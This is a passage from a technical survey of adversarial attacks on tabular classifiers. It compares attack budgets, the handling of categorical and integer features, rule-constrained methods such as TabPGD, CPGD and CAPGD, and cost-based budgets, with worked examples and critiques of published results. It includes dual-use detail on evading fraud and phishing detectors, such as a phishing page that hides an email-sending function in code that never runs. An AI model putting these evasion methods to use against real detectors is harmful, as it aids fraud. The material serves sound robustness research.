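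They searched with random, coordinate-by-coordinate and greedy methods instead of FGSM or PGD, because their detector is a set of boosted decision trees, which has no useful gradient, and many of the raw changes are discrete. For a neural network, the scaler-inside-the-model approach extends to attacking $f(\varphi(h(x)))$, where $h$ is the feature engineering. Sums and ratios have gradients, but a count within a time window has no useful one, because it stays constant until a payment crosses the edge of the window and then jumps by one.

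### A range-scaled attack beside plain PGD

CaFA shows how hard it can be to compare budgets even within one paper. Its attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to columns of different types and limits what Ben-Tov and colleagues call the standardized $L_\infty$ norm:

$$\max_j \frac{|\delta_j|}{R_j} \le \epsilon,$$

where $R_j$ is the range of feature $j$ and the maximum covers only numerical and ordered features. Despite the name, this is min-max scaling and has nothing to do with z-scores. Their budget is $\epsilon = 1/30$, so each of these features can move by a thirtieth of its range. In the customer table that would be about 33,300 of income and 2.4 years of age. A reader who took "standardized" to mean z-scored would expect about 670 and 0.4 years.

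As a baseline, they ran plain PGD with $\epsilon = 100$ and a step size of 1 for up to 100 iterations, stopping early on success. They give no units for epsilon or the step size. If the attack ran on normalised inputs, each step would span a feature's full range or one standard deviation, depending on the normalisation. If it ran in original units, a step would be one year of age or one unit of income, but the full range of a feature that is a proportion between 0 and 1.

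Under either reading, the budget of 100 has no effect. The basic PGD they describe starts at the original input and takes 100 steps of size 1, which can move each feature by at most 100. The projection therefore never changes anything, and the step size and early stopping determine how far the attack goes.

One result is weak evidence that epsilon is measured in the features' original units. On the Adult dataset, which records people's age, working hours and income class, Ben-Tov and colleagues repaired the plain PGD examples to obey rules mined from the data. Among the repaired examples that obeyed the rules and still fooled the network, the largest change to any ordered feature, as a share of that feature's range, averaged about 1%. A step of one year or one working hour is about that size, whereas a step of one standard deviation is usually much larger. However, the repair may have shrunk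 the changes, so this result doesn't settle the question.

The missing unit affects how to read the main comparison between plain PGD and TabPGD. Plain PGD fooled the standard neural networks on every test row in all three datasets, but at most 5% of its examples obeyed the mined rules. After the repair, the share that both obeyed the rules and fooled the network was 2.3% on a phishing dataset, 14.1% on a bank-marketing dataset and 8.5% on Adult. The corresponding shares for TabPGD with the same kind of repair were 67.0%, 28.4% and 32.5%.

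Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose each attack's settings to maximise its rate of feasible success. This is a fair way to compare attacks as tools, but it does not isolate the value of the new algorithm. TabPGD's steps and limits were proportional to each feature's range, while plain PGD's were not, so some of the gap may come from the scaling alone. Running plain PGD with $\epsilon = 1/30$ on min-max features would separate the effect of scaling from that of the rest of the algorithm.

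## How are categories, whole numbers, fixed fields and rules between columns handled?

Plain PGD treats every column as a number that can take any value within its budget. Suppose a lender's table uses min-max scaling, and an attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 has moved every field of one loan application as far as it can. In original units, the row might look like this:

| Field | Original | After the attack | Problem |
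|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 | 6,000 | None |
| Term (months) | 36 | 38.4 | The lender offers only 36 or 60 |
| Monthly interest rate | 1.0% | 1.2% | The lender sets it, not the applicant |
| Monthly instalment | 332 | 482 | It doesn't follow from amount, rate and term |
| Open accounts | 8 | 12.5 | Not a whole number |
| All accounts, open or closed | 15 | 9 | Fewer than the open accounts |
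| Home (rent, own, mortgage) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | No such category |

A loan of 6,000 over 38.4 months at 1.2% a month has an instalment of about 196, less than half the figure in the attacked row. No applicant could submit this row, and the lender's software might reject it before it reached the model.

An adversarial example is feasible if it obeys the data's types, ranges and rules between columns. Plain PGD can fail to find any feasible examples. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked a neural network trained on LCLD, a credit dataset built from records of the lender Lending Club. PGD fooled the network on 22.2% of the applications, but none of the attacked rows obeyed all the rules.

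### A small budget cannot change a category

Neural networks often receive a category as a one-hot vector, which has one column per possible value, with a 1 in the column for the actual value and 0 everywhere else. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attack can lower the 1 only as far as $1 - \epsilon$ and raise a 0 only as far as $\epsilon$. Another column can therefore become the largest only if $\epsilon > 1 - \epsilon$, which requires a budget above 0.5.

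A full change between one-hot categories moves one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Under $L_2$, the smallest change that produces a tie moves both columns to 0.5, a distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$.

| Norm | Budget for a tie | Budget for a full category change |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $L_2$ | 0.71 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

These costs hold only if the columns still contain zeros and ones. Some pipelines z-score the one-hot columns too. The column for a category with frequency $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a full change between two categories with frequencies $p$ and $q$ then costs

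$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p(1-p)} + \frac{1}{q(1-q)}}.$$

When one-hot columns are standardised, switching a row from one category to another moves it an L2 distance of about 2.8 if each category covers half the rows, but about 10.2 if one covers half and the other 1%. Switching to a rarer category therefore uses more of the perturbation budget, regardless of how hard the switch is in practice.

A budget too small to change a category can still lower the score substantially through fractional values. Suppose an occupation field is one-hot encoded into 100 columns. In a linear model, half of the columns have a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of −0.5, and the applicant's occupation has a weight of 0.5. Switching to another occupation lowers the score by at most 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attack can lower the applicant's own column to 0.9 and raise all 50 negative columns to 0.1, which lowers the score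 by 2.55. If the evaluator then sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, the applicant's original occupation and score are restored.

### Fixed fields and whole numbers

The usual way to protect fixed fields is a mask, a vector $m$ with a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for every other field. Multiplying the gradient $g$ by the mask element by element removes the fixed fields from every step. For FGSM, the perturbation becomes $\epsilon\, m_i\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and its predicted gain is $\epsilon \sum_i m_i |g_i|$.

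With an $L_2$ budget, the mask has to be applied before the gradient is normalised. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the second field is fixed, masking first gives a full-length step, whereas normalising first gives (0.6, 0.8), which masking then shortens to 0.6 of the full length. PGD's random start also needs the mask, or it will move the fixed fields before the first gradient step.

Choosing the mask means deciding which fields a real attacker controls. In LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues fixed 19 fields that Lending Club controls. Some fields, such as the keyword counts in the PDF attack described earlier, can only increase. For these, the attack can clip each value to the interval from $x_i$ to $x_i + \epsilon$.

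Counts and ages must also stay whole. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, round each changed value towards the original, so that 8 accounts raised to 12.5 become 12, and 15 lowered to 9.4 become 10. Rounding in this direction cannot exceed the budget, whereas rounding to the nearest integer can. For example, with a radius of 2.6, an attack can raise 15 to 17.6, which rounds to 18, a change of 3.

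Rounding can also undo a successful attack. Suppose the true class has a score of 0.3 and each extra account lowers it by 0.25. Adding 1.4 accounts brings the score to −0.05 and flips the label, but rounding down to one account raises the score to 0.05 and restores the original label. An evaluation should therefore run the model again on the rounded row and count only the attacks that still succeed.

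A small budget can prevent a whole-number column from changing at all. If $\epsilon$ is a thirtieth of each column's range, a count that runs from 0 to 20 has a radius of 0.67, which is less than one unit.

### TabPGD, step by step

TabPGD, the attack in Ben-Tov and colleagues' CaFA system, deals with column types inside the PGD loop instead of repairing the row at the end. Its budget, as described earlier, is a share $\epsilon$ of each ordered column's range $R_i$. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe these steps:

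1. Start at a random point that is within the budget and already obeys the column types.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each ordered column by $\alpha R_i\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, so that a column with a wide range takes larger steps.
4. Leave continuous values as they are and round whole-number columns.
5. For each categorical field, add the new gradient to a running total and switch to the category with the largest total.
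6. Clip each value to its valid range and then to the budget.
7. Stop if the model misclassifies the row. Otherwise return to step 2, for up to 100 iterations.

In step 5, switching from renting to owning changes the loss by roughly $g_{\text{own}} - g_{\text{rent}}$. The second term is the same for every new category, so the category with the largest gradient entry gives the largest estimated increase in loss. Suppose the gradients for (rent, own, mortgage) are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3) in the first iteration and (−0.1, 0.5, 0.0) in the second. The attack first chooses mortgage. After the second iteration, the totals are (−0.3, 0.6, 0.3), so it switches to own. Each estimate is rough because a gradient describes only small changes, and a category switch is a large one. Adding up gradients from several points makes the choice depend less on any single estimate.

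Rounding inside the attack loop can keep a whole-number feature from ever changing. Ben-Tov and colleagues use $\epsilon = 1/30$ and a step size of $\epsilon/100$. For ages with a range of 72 years, the radius is 2.4 years and one step is 0.024 years, so rounding to the nearest year after a step restores the old age. Their pseudocode leaves updating whole numbers to a helper function, which would need to keep an unrounded copy or force a minimum move of one year. Clipping after rounding can also produce a fraction. If the original age is 40, clipping can turn a rounded 43 into 42.4, so the limits should be whole numbers, here 38 and 42.

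The budget covers only the ordered columns, so TabPGD can change every category at once without using any of it. Plain PGD with $\epsilon = 1/30$ on one-hot columns could not change any. The two attacks therefore search very different regions even when their epsilons match. An extension called CWL0 limits how many features change by running TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the feature whose change seems to contribute least to the loss. On a phishing dataset with 10 features, this cut the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 2.1 among examples that were both feasible and successful.

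TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, represents each category by an embedding, a learned vector of continuous numbers, instead of a one-hot vector. To attack it, Ben-Tov and colleagues took a gradient step on the embedding and then chose the category whose embedding was nearest. If the embedding is a single number, with renting at 0 and owning at 1, a step from 0 to 0.4 leaves the category as renting, while a step to 0.6 changes it to owning. Steps that are too small never change the category, so Ben-Tov and colleagues searched for the step size that gave the most successes.

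### Rules as a penalty in the loss

Masks and rounding work on one column at a time, so they can't keep the instalment consistent with the loan amount. Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (CPGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper, subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss that PGD maximises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta).$$

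A penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. CPGD builds it from the form of the rule:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0, a - b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b\rvert$ |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties |

In the loan example, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and the open accounts cannot outnumber all accounts. The penalty for the attacked row is

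$$\min(|38.4 - 36|, |38.4 - 60|) + \max(0, 12.5 - 9) = 2.4 + 3.5 = 5.9.$$

Its gradient pushes the term down towards 36, the open accounts down and the total number of accounts up.

"Or" rules, such as one that allows only 36 or 60 months, are hard for a gradient method. To get from 36 to 60, the attack has to pass through 48, where the penalty reaches 12, and until then the penalty gradient pushes it back towards 36. The 2021 version includes only convex penalties in the gradient and uses a repair function after each step to handle the remaining rules.

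Equalities are also difficult because the penalty $|a - b|$ has the same slope however small the violation is, so fixed-size steps jump back and forth across the exact value without landing on it. Units matter here too, because in original units the instalment is 286 away from the correct figure, which would outweigh the 5.9 from the other two rules.

The 2021 experiment on LCLD compared CPGD with plain PGD and with PGD followed by a solver, which searches for nearby values that satisfy the rules. The experiment used 4,000 applications, features scaled to the range 0 to 1 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.2.

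| Attack | Obeys the rules within the budget | Fools the network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |

The solver rarely found a valid row within the budget, and the few it found no longer fooled the network. CPGD fooled the network about as often as PGD did, but fewer than half of the rows that fooled it also obeyed the rules. Running CPGD for 2,000 iterations instead of 1,000 raised its success rate only to 10.75%. MOEVA, a search attack that needs no gradients, succeeded on 97.48% of the same applications, so the network was far less robust than the other results suggest.

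### CAPGD: adaptive steps and exact repairs

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that CPGD failed partly because it used a fixed schedule of step sizes and a single starting point. Their replacement, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps CPGD's penalty and changes the search in four ways.

- **Adaptive steps.** The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed region. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the penalised loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
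- **Momentum.** Each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which damps zigzags.
- **Two starts.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
- **Repair.** When a rule defines one column by a formula, the attack recomputes that column after every step.

For the loan, the repair replaces the instalment of 482 with 196, the value calculated from the attacked amount, rate and term, so the equality holds exactly. In the final version of the paper, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy note that the repair also preserves ranges, types and fixed fields, but it doesn't guarantee the other rules between columns. It can push a row over budget, which the projection in the next iteration corrects.

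The tests used an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 and counted infeasible examples as correctly classified. On URL, a dataset of phishing and legitimate web addresses, and without an attack, a TabTransformer network recognised 93.6% of the phishing addresses. Its accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

Removing only the adaptive steps from CAPGD raised accuracy under attack from 10.9% to 34.6%. Removing either start raised it by less than two percentage points, and removing the repair made no difference. The repair mattered much more on LCLD, which has a formula for the instalment. A TabNet model's accuracy there was 6.3% under the full attack and 30.4% without the repair.

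None of these removals brings accuracy anywhere near 91.9%, which raises doubts about the CPGD baseline. The group's 2023 preprint reports results for the same three architectures on URL, with the same accuracy before the attack and the same budget:

| Model | No attack | CPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2023 | CPGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 21.8% | 19.3% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
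| RLN | 94.4% | 21.7% | 26.6% | 92.8% | 12.6% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 54.7% | 58.2% | 90.7% | 56.3% |

In 2023, CPGD was the stronger attack on two of the three models. Its step schedule may explain the change. For step $k$ of $K$, both papers give the step size as

$$\eta^{(k)} = \epsilon \cdot 10^{-(1 + \lfloor k / \lfloor K/7 \rfloor \rfloor)}.$$

With 1,000 steps, the first 142 each have a size of $0.1\epsilon$, which is more than enough to cover the budget. The 2024 tests used 10 steps, so the sizes are $0.1\epsilon$, $0.01\epsilon$, $0.001\epsilon$ and so on. If each step is as long as its nominal size, they add up to about $0.11\epsilon$, and CPGD could use only about a ninth of its budget. The 2023 preprint also reports 10 steps and the same formula, but an attack that limited could hardly have cut accuracy to 21.8%, so its code probably differed from that description. The fall from 91.9%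 to 10.9% is therefore poor evidence of how much CAPGD's design adds, although 10.9% does show that the model is fragile.

The budget of 0.5 also limits what the attack can do to categories. The 2024 paper says that it uses $L_2$ because the norm suits both numerical and categorical features. Its appendix describes one-hot encoding for LCLD, with 47 input columns. (Its summary table lists 28 features, presumably before encoding.) The 2021 paper gives the largest possible distance on LCLD as 6.86, the square root of 47, so it counted every one-hot column separately. If the 2024 experiments measured distance the same way, changing a category would move the input by 1.41, and even reaching a tie between two categories would move it by 0.71. Flipping a yes-or-no column or changing the loan term from 36 to 60 months would move it by 1. All of these changes would exceed the budget.

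The reported accuracies therefore probably describe an attacker who can alter amounts and counts but cannot claim to own a rented home. Simonetto and colleagues also tried larger budgets with CAA, which runs CAPGD and then MOEVA. For a TabTransformer on LCLD, accuracy was 7.9% at a budget of 0.5, 2.2% at 1 and 7.1% at 5. Only the budget of 5 allows a full category change, yet the attack succeeded less often there than at 1, so CAA must have missed adversarial examples that the larger budget allowed.

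### Mining rules and projecting onto them

Simonetto and colleagues identified the rules for LCLD by hand. For a new table, a program can instead look for patterns that hold in the training data. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every rule of a given form and deletes each one that any row in the data breaks. Suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns and contains only the rows (no, no) and (yes, yes). The row (no, no) breaks the rule "at least one is yes", and (yes, yes) breaks "at least one is no", so the algorithm deletes both. The two remaining rules together require the columns to be equal.

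The number of possible rules grows very quickly, so Sheatsley and colleagues used a single form of rule, which they chose because it gives the attacker the most freedom. Each rule lists one value per column and requires a row to match at least one of them. Numerical values first have to be grouped into bins, so a change that stays within one bin does not affect whether a row satisfies the rules.

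CaFA mines denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of comparisons between two rows. For example, a rule might forbid page A from having both at least as large a share of empty links as page B and a larger share of external links. If all of page B's links are empty and none are external, page A can't have 100% empty links and 20% external ones, which Ben-Tov and colleagues give as an example of an impossible web page. The miner allows each rule a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few faulty rows don't eliminate a useful rule.

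The mined rule sets were tested on data from a bank's marketing campaign. Completeness is the share of genuine test rows that the rules accept. Soundness was measured by altering accepted rows to break one of four known rules, then counting how often the mined rules caught the violation.

| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
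| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's rules missed more than nine in ten violations. The chosen denial constraints caught three-quarters of them but rejected almost 12% of genuine customers. Not all of the four known rules hold without exception. One requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" if the bank has never contacted the customer before, which is true by definition. Another requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, but a student could be married.

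After TabPGD finds an adversarial row, CaFA passes it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 may change only some of the features, starting with those whose current values satisfy the fewest rules, and CaFA uses binary search to find the smallest number that lets the row satisfy them all. Z3 doesn't take the classifier into account, so its changes may undo the misclassification. On the phishing dataset, the network misclassified 99.8% of rows after TabPGD, but only 19.4% satisfied the denial constraints. After projection with Z3, 88.5% satisfied them and 78.5% were still misclassified. The share of rows that were misclassified and also satisfied the constraints rose from 19.3% to the 67.0% mentioned earlier.

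### Do rules make a model robust?

Any example that obeys the data's rules and stays within the budget is also available to an attacker who ignores those rules. A model's true robust accuracy is therefore at least as high against attacks that obey the rules as against unrestricted ones. Researchers disagree about how much higher it is.

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that domains with rules are naturally more robust than images. They attacked a phishing detector and a network-intrusion detector with PGD, and up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke rules mined from the data. They then used a solver, which could change up to 20% of the features, to make these examples obey the rules. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

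Much of that recovery may reflect failed repairs. The solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing examples, and Sheatsley and colleagues counted all of these as correctly classified. This is a reasonable way to score one particular attack, since a system that checks the rules would reject such inputs, but feasible adversarial examples may still exist near those rows. When Sheatsley and colleagues used their own attack, which changes one feature at a time, the solver could repair nearly 100% of the examples.

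An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), reached almost the opposite conclusion: that the domains it studied were "as vulnerable as their unconstrained counterparts". It reports misclassification rates above 95% with attacks that obey the rules, and about 50% when the attacker controls only five randomly chosen features.

Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that the 2021 result came from poorly adapted attacks. They repeated the phishing test with Valiant's rules. Their reimplementation of Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD produced feasible, successful examples for 32.4% of rows, a tuned PGD for 67.1% and CaFA for 87.6%. The rules were the same in all three tests, so the differences come from the attacks. They also ran CaFA on two other datasets and with both kinds of rules:

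| Dataset | Tuned PGD, Valiant's rules | CaFA, Valiant's rules | CaFA, denial constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 67.1% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | 26.9% | 87.8% | 27.3% |
| Adult income | 51.2% | 83.2% | 32.4% |

The first two columns of results support their reply, because Valiant's rules offer little protection there against an attack designed for tables. But these rules are weak, and TabPGD suits them unusually well because a change of a thirtieth of a column's range often stays within one bin. Sheatsley and colleagues let PGD move numerical columns by up to 0.35, about a third of their range, so the two groups also tested different budgets.

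In the last column, CaFA's success rate on the bank data falls from 87.8% to 27.3% under stricter rules. Some of that fall may be real robustness, but some may come from a solver that ignores the classifier or from rules that reject genuine customers. These experiments can't separate the three causes.

A rule between columns can stop one attack without stopping others. In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues added yes-or-no columns to LCLD, each computed from two existing features. The column is "yes" when exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and an attacked row has to keep it consistent. This function has no useful gradient, and CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero. MOEVA's fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%, so testing with CPGD alone would have made the defence look perfect.

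The most direct test of feasibility is to build the attacked object. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 real phishing pages that their detector recognised, then tried to edit each page and its address by hand to match each attack's output. With their best variants, they could build a working page that evaded the detector for 6 of the 11 (about 55%). One output required an address one character longer with one fewer digit, and an added function that sends data by email. They put the function in a part of the script that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before.

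With only eleven pages, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%. In this sample, projecting onto the mined rules produced no more working pages than changing as few features as possible. The denial constraints included coarse rules, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones about how the shares of different kinds of links depend on each other.

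## Is distance in feature space the right budget for a table?

Rules between columns restrict an attack to rows that could exist, but they don't limit how far it may move a row. Most researchers set that limit with a norm. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used an $L_p$ norm in the attack's objective. The reviewers attribute this to habit, since norms fit the attacks that people had already built for images, and to the lack of a standard alternative.

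Norms do have practical advantages. Anyone can compute one without knowing what the columns mean, projecting onto a norm ball is easy, and two groups that use the same dataset, scaler and epsilon search the same region. Even FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, which could have measured its budget in money because it deals with fraud, uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and masks the fields a fraudster can't change.

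The objection to using distance as the budget is that equal distances can differ in price, visibility and plausibility. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, imagine a fraud detector with two inputs, the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from \$200 to \$201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and the fraudster may not care. An undetected payment of \$2,000 does more harm than one of \$201, although it is much further from the original \$200.

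For a real card-payment dataset, they estimate that faking the device type costs \$0.10, registering an email address at another domain \$0.20, and buying a stolen card of another type about \$20. All three changes switch between one-hot categories, so each has an $L_\infty$ size of 1.

| Change | $L_\infty$ size | Cost | Profit on a \$15 payment | Profit on a \$200 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
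| Device type | 1 | \$0.10 | \$14.90 | \$199.90 |
| Email domain | 1 | \$0.20 | \$14.80 | \$199.80 |
| Card type | 1 | \$20.00 | −\$5.00 | \$180.00 |
| All three | 1 | \$20.30 | −\$5.30 | \$179.70 |

The new card costs 200 times as much as the new device, but $L_\infty$ assigns both changes the same distance. It also assigns the same distance to one change as to three. $L_0$ counts the changes, but it still weights a new device and a new card equally.

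### LowProFool: charging more for important features

One way to repair the norm is to weight it. LowProFool, which He and colleagues describe in TabAttackBench as an updated DeepFool for tables, looks for a change that leads the model to a chosen wrong class $t$ while keeping a weighted distance small:

$$\min_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, t) + \lambda \|v \odot \delta\|_2.$$

The weight $v_i$ is the absolute Pearson correlation between feature $i$ and the label, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance matters relative to misclassification. The idea is that a loan officer checks the most important features most closely, so changes to other features are easier to miss.

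In the three-feature logistic regression from the start, suppose the correlations are proportional to the sizes of the weights, $(2, -1, 0.5)$. The smallest change in LowProFool's weighted norm that reaches the boundary is then $(-0.075, +0.15, -0.3)$. Each feature's change lowers the score by 0.15, so the least influential feature moves furthest. The plain $L_2$ solution, $(-0.171, +0.086, -0.043)$, moves the most influential feature furthest. Its Euclidean length is 0.196, compared with 0.34 for LowProFool's.

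A longer Euclidean distance therefore does not show that LowProFool failed. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) compared LowProFool with other attacks. On a logistic regression for the Diabetes dataset, its average Euclidean change was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for DeepFool. They rated LowProFool the most perceptible of the three minimal-change attacks they tested, but they did not measure the weighted distance that LowProFool minimises.

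In two patient records, LowProFool raised glucose from below 90 to 199, and in one of them it also raised body mass index from around 30 to 67. These two features have the most influence on that model, so the weighting evidently didn't prevent large changes to them.

Correlation is also a doubtful guide to what an attacker can do. It measures a linear relationship, so a feature whose risk is high at both ends of its range can have a correlation near zero, and the attack may then change it with almost no penalty. A field that hardly predicts default may also be very hard to change in practice. The method also needs numerical features.

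### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost. In their main experiments the cost of an attack is a sum over features, and the attacker may spend up to $\epsilon$:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le \epsilon.$$

The price of changing a feature can differ for increases and decreases, and prices can be set for categorical features as easily as for numerical ones. The prices of changes to several features also add up, whereas $L_\infty$ measures only the largest change.

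A fixed budget still assumes that every row is worth the same to the attacker. So they define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, $u = g(x') - c(x, x')$, and let the attacker proceed only if the utility is at least some margin $\tau$. If the attack doesn't change the gain, this amounts to a separate budget for each row:

$$c(x, x') \le \epsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau.$$

A fraudster who wants a margin of at least \$50 on each payment could spend up to \$450 to get a \$500 payment through, but only \$10 on a \$60 payment, which is too little for a new card.

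They tried both budgets on three datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Gain | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts, bot or human | 3,400 | Number of followers | \$0.025 to \$2 per unit |
| Card payments, fraudulent or not | 600,000 | Amount of the payment | \$0.10 to \$20 |
| Home-loan applications | 300,000 | Amount of the loan | \$0.10 to \$1,000, plus \$1 per \$1 of extra income |

The Universal Greedy attack doesn't use gradients. It tries every affordable change to a single field, takes the one that raises the target class's score most per dollar, and repeats. On card payments, it had a higher success rate than PGD and spent less, even when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. Against TabNet, its successful attacks cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones.

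PGD needed some adapting for that comparison. For numerical features with a fixed price $w_i$ per unit, the cost budget is a weighted $L_1$ ball, $\sum_i w_i|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. When a step overspends, the projection shrinks each change by an amount proportional to its price:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i| - \lambda w_i,\, 0),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the total comes to exactly $\epsilon$. If a step proposes raising two features by 3 units each, at prices of 1 and 2, the bill is 9. A budget of 4 gives $\lambda = 1$ and leaves changes of 2 and 1. The counterpart of FGSM for this ball would put the whole budget on the feature with the largest $|g_i|/w_i$, the most loss per dollar, which is close to what Universal Greedy does with actual changes in the score.

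Categorical features fit less well. To get a region that PGD can project onto, Kireev and colleagues let a row move part of the way between categories for part of the price, so \$10 buys half of a \$20 card. They use this region for adversarial training, where speed matters. A real attacker can't buy half a card, and at the listed prices can buy only a new device and a new email domain, whether the budget is \$1, \$3 or \$10.

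In the same price list, all three changes together cost \$20.30, so a budget of \$30 should work as well as no limit. Yet the average success rate across three models was 56.6% at \$30 and 68.2% without a limit. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the search at \$30 missed adversarial examples that were within budget.

Adversarial training with a fixed cost budget protected both the payment and the loan models against attackers who spent no more than that budget. On home loans, it did little against attackers who sought a profit, and in some settings it increased their profit. Training with a separate budget for each row worked better against these attackers. With a margin of \$1 million, it cut the attack success rate by 40% and left accuracy at 68%.

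They also checked whether any defence was worth having by training models with every field the attacker could change set to zero, which makes them immune to the attack. On Twitter accounts, such a model's accuracy was 77.3%, against 77.5% for the ordinary model, so adversarial training could add almost nothing. On card payments it was 68.5%, and the model trained against a \$30 budget did worse, at 66%. Any evaluation of a defence for tables could include this baseline, whatever its budget.

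The loan figures deserve some caution because they count the whole loan as gain, as if the borrower kept all of it. That is why average profits ran from \$400,000 to \$600,000, sums so large that the prices hardly matter. Changing every field on the price list except income and outside credit scores costs about \$4,340, so an attacker who only wants to break even on a large loan can afford all of those changes.

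Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true label to stay the same. They argue that this requirement is counterproductive for tables, since a feasible attack within the budget is a threat whether or not the true label changes. That makes sense for a bank counting losses to fraud, but a change can also make the new decision correct, as with the loan applicant who becomes unemployed.

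### Four measures of how visible a change is

He and colleagues keep the idea of imperceptibility and split it into parts. Three of their quantitative measures are familiar: proximity is the $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance, sparsity is the number of changed features, and sensitivity is the sum of changes in units of each feature's standard deviation, as described earlier. The new one is deviation, the Mahalanobis distance between the original row and the attacked one:

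$$\mathrm{MD} = \sqrt{\delta^\top V^{-1} \delta},$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the data. It charges more for changes that go against the correlations. Suppose income and loan amount are both z-scored and have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. The $L_\infty$ size is 1 and the $L_2$ size 1.41 in both cases.

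The measure depends only on the change to the row, though. A row that moves from the edge of the data towards the middle gets the same deviation as one that moves just as far outwards, so a high value doesn't show that the attacked row is an outlier.

He and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on five datasets and three kinds of model. On logistic regression the two attacks gave identical results, as they should on a linear model:

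| Dataset | Numerical features | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Features changed | $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 of 12 | 85.3% | 85.0% | 3.7 | 0.56 |
| German Credit | 5 of 20 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 4 of 11 | 79.6% | 79.3% | 3.9 | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 8 of 8 | 76.6% | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 of 30 | 98.2% | 96.9% | 30.0 | 1.53 |

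The success rates are almost the same as the accuracies, probably because the attacks flipped nearly every prediction. Rows that the model had got wrong then became right and didn't count as successes. A budget of 0.3 seems to have been large enough to defeat these models completely. That would also explain why PGD's extra steps added at most about two percentage points on the neural networks.

For FGSM and PGD, proximity and sparsity add little to what a reader could work out from epsilon and the column types. Both attacks move almost every numerical feature, and neither can switch a one-hot category with a budget below 0.5, so sparsity is close to the number of numerical features. If $k$ features all move by 0.3, the $L_2$ size of the perturbation is $0.3\sqrt{k}$, and the measured sizes are 87% to 94% of that.

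Deviation could have added information, but its published values don't fit the formula. A Mahalanobis distance can never be smaller than the largest change in a single feature, measured in standard deviations, and that change is at least the sensitivity divided by the number of features. On Diabetes the sensitivity is 1.69 over 8 features, so the deviation should be at least 0.21, but the reported value is 0.14. The published values probably include some extra rescaling. If it was the same for every attack, comparisons within a dataset still hold, and FGSM's deviation on Diabetes is about four times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

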